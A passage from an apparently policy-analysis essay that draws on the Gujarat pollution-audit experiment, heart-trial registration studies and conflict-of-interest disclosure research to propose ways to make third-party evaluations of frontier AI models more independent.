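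The pattern was clearest for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but 59% were above it when measured again. Many of the auditors' figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough for the plant to comply but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Particulate readings just below the limit | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
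|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The gap between the auditors' readings and the repeat measurements shrank but didn't disappear. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution for plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from using more honest auditors.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollutant concentrations fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the overall fall, which was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

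The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This may be because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. According to its records, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

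Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the plants under the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers hadn't randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because an auditor could keep the higher fee and still file a false report if nobody repeated the measurements, and an auditor known for leniency would still attract more clients without random assignment. Their results cover only two years, and they warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

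Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now picks the auditors without input from them or the regulator, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL is a research network that the four researchers belong to, so it has an interest in showing that their work changed policy. Its account gives no figures on audit accuracy under the statewide scheme.

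### Assigning and paying AI evaluators the same way

The Gujarat package makes it less profitable for an auditor to falsify or soften a report, and it stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor. It doesn't prevent anyone from choosing convenient questions, but that mattered less in Gujarat, where the regulator had already set the list of pollutants.

Anthropic has suggested pooled funding for AI evaluators, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage has also raised the idea of a pool that the industry would pay into. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. A pool would help because, as Tech Policy Press notes, many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate.

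A pool wouldn't remove every benefit a developer can offer. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts free credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. The pool would have to pay for those credits too, or the law would have to guarantee them to every qualified evaluator. The EU's Code of Practice already does part of this by telling developers of models with systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

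Assigning evaluators at random would require a stronger law. A Gujarat plant that refused to submit an audit could lose its water and electricity, whereas an AI developer can usually turn an evaluator away. The law would have to make the developer admit any evaluator drawn, including one that had criticised it before. The developer could fairly object if the evaluator had ties to a rival or couldn't keep the model secure, but someone else would have to rule on the objection, because otherwise the developer could reject evaluators until it got a lenient one.

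The small number of evaluators is another obstacle to random assignment, which is useful only if several organisations can each carry out the same assessment. Gujarat's experiment had dozens of audit firms that could all do the same job. The four assessors that OpenAI hired in November 2026 have different specialities, so choosing among them at random would largely decide what got tested. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the FRONTIER Act, the proposed federal law on outside verification, would create a market that attracts engineers and auditors. That would make random assignment more practical, but if developers chose their own verifiers, the market could resemble Gujarat's before the experiment.

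Spot checks are weaker when each evaluator does only a few assessments. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If a team falsified one reading at each of 15 plants, and the colleges repeated each reading with a probability of 20%, they would remeasure at least one of the false readings with a probability of

$$1-0.8^{15}\approx 0.96$$

If an AI evaluator softened one finding in each of three assessments, there would be only a 49% chance that a check covered at least one of them. Raising this to 96% would require rechecking about two thirds of the evaluator's findings. But a second evaluator can often rerun a software test cheaply if the developer keeps the tested version of the model available.

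Judgements, such as whether a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is low, are harder to recheck. Two competent evaluators can disagree about the same evidence, so an evaluator paid a bonus for matching the second one might only learn to give the expected answer. The accuracy bonus would work better for narrow findings, such as how often a model obeys a dangerous request.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead of evaluators that developers choose. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses money, which gives it a reason to investigate properly. This incentive is weaker for the largest disasters, where the damage exceeds what the insurer can lose. Suppose an insurer can lose at most $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but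 the insurer's expected loss is $10 million, so it has too little reason to pay for a thorough check.

Government testers would not depend on developers' fees. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI's security evaluations may be rigorous but aren't independent of industry influence, and that the public also needs tests for problems such as breaches of privacy.

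### Declaring the outcome before the test

Even a fair auditor can't report results that are withheld from her. Medical researchers have dealt with selective disclosure by registering trials. Before a trial starts, they publicly state what they will measure and which outcome is the main one. Otherwise, they could measure many things and emphasise whichever turned out best. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of seeming to help on any one measure, it has a 22% chance of seeming to help on at least one of ten independent measures.

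*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier teams had registered their trials before publication, while all of the later ones had.

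Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the fall in the share of successful trials. Later drugs might have been tested against stronger alternatives, but the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Journals' preference for positive results doesn't explain the fall, since it would have raised the share of successes. But ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the NHLBI had become more closely involved in designing and running the trials.

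The trials' main outcomes changed too. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries, which a drug can often improve without saving lives. Later trials mostly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. This change doesn't explain the whole fall in successes, because among trials that counted such events, about 7 of 14 succeeded before 2000, compared with 1 of 21 afterwards.

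The best evidence for registration comes from the later trials' other outcomes. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that wasn't their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to make those measures their main outcomes, 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. This assumes that the twelve include neither of the two trials that succeeded on their main outcome.

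Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the change, because they couldn't separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. All the trials after that year were registered, and none of the earlier ones were. They also caution that their findings may not apply to company-run trials. They found no link between industry co-sponsorship and success, but this is weak evidence because many of the earlier articles didn't disclose who had helped to pay.

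An AI developer could similarly register which model it will test, which questions and software it will use, and what score would count as dangerous. Registering how many variants it will try would also expose the kind of selection that private testing on Chatbot Arena allows. An outside body would have to keep the dated records, but no extra evaluators would be needed.

But a developer can cheat on registration more easily than a drug company can. A large heart trial takes years and involves thousands of patients, so it is hard to run one secretly before registering it. A developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the score and then register the test as if it hadn't been run. Registration would therefore work best for tests that the developer can't run alone, such as those whose questions an outsider keeps secret.

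Somebody must also refuse results from unregistered tests. Many leading medical journals did this by making registration a condition of publication. AI developers can publish results on their own websites, so regulators, large customers or the organisations that run benchmarks would have to insist on registration. A rule that covered only favourable announcements would miss results a developer prefers to keep quiet, so developers should have to report the result of every registered safety test, including tests of models they never release.

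### Telling people about the stake

Disclosing a conflict of interest is much easier than removing it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. The hope is that listeners who know an adviser's stake will discount the advice by the right amount, as the regulator does in the cheap-talk model.

Experiments by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, suggest that people generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers who had admitted their stake felt freer to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to do so.

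Suppose a fund is worth $100 a share, and an adviser who earns a commission on it tells a client it is worth $110. The client believes her. If the adviser must disclose the commission, she expects the client to be sceptical and says $125. The client takes off $10 and values it at $115, further from the truth than before. Disclosure helps the client only if it increases his discount by more than it increases the adviser's exaggeration.

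In a later paper by the same team, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), two studies examined why disclosure can make advisers more biased, and a third showed that disclosure backfires when listeners don't discount the advice enough. A fourth study found a remedy in showing people biased and unbiased advice at the same time and pointing out the contrast.

Real advisers also have reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, added reputation to an experiment in which advisers told clients how much money was in jars of coins and gained if the clients overvalued a particular jar. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. This wouldn't reassure a reader of AI evaluations if developers choose the evaluators, because evaluators then compete to please the developers and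 the reader has no say in who gets hired.

The experimental results are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and social norms reduced the harmful effects of disclosure in some experiments. They argue that these experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who sincerely believes in a drug, or an engineer who sincerely believes in his company's model, gives no such clue. Cain helped produce the original finding, so he has some stake in defending it, but readers can check his criticism against the designs of the experiments.

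Disclosure is still useful even if ordinary readers don't correct for conflicts of interest properly. It helps journalists and rival experts decide where to look, and it made the Cochrane comparison possible. For AI evaluations, a standard declaration such as the one called for in AEF-1 would serve these purposes with little effort. It shouldn't replace limits on conflicts, since an evaluator who has declared a tie to a developer may feel freer to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

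The side-by-side remedy would be easy to apply to benchmark scores. ARC Prize did something close to it when it published GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores together. A safety report could also print the developer's estimate of a risk next to an independent evaluator's. But the evaluator would need access to the model, which only the developer can give before release.
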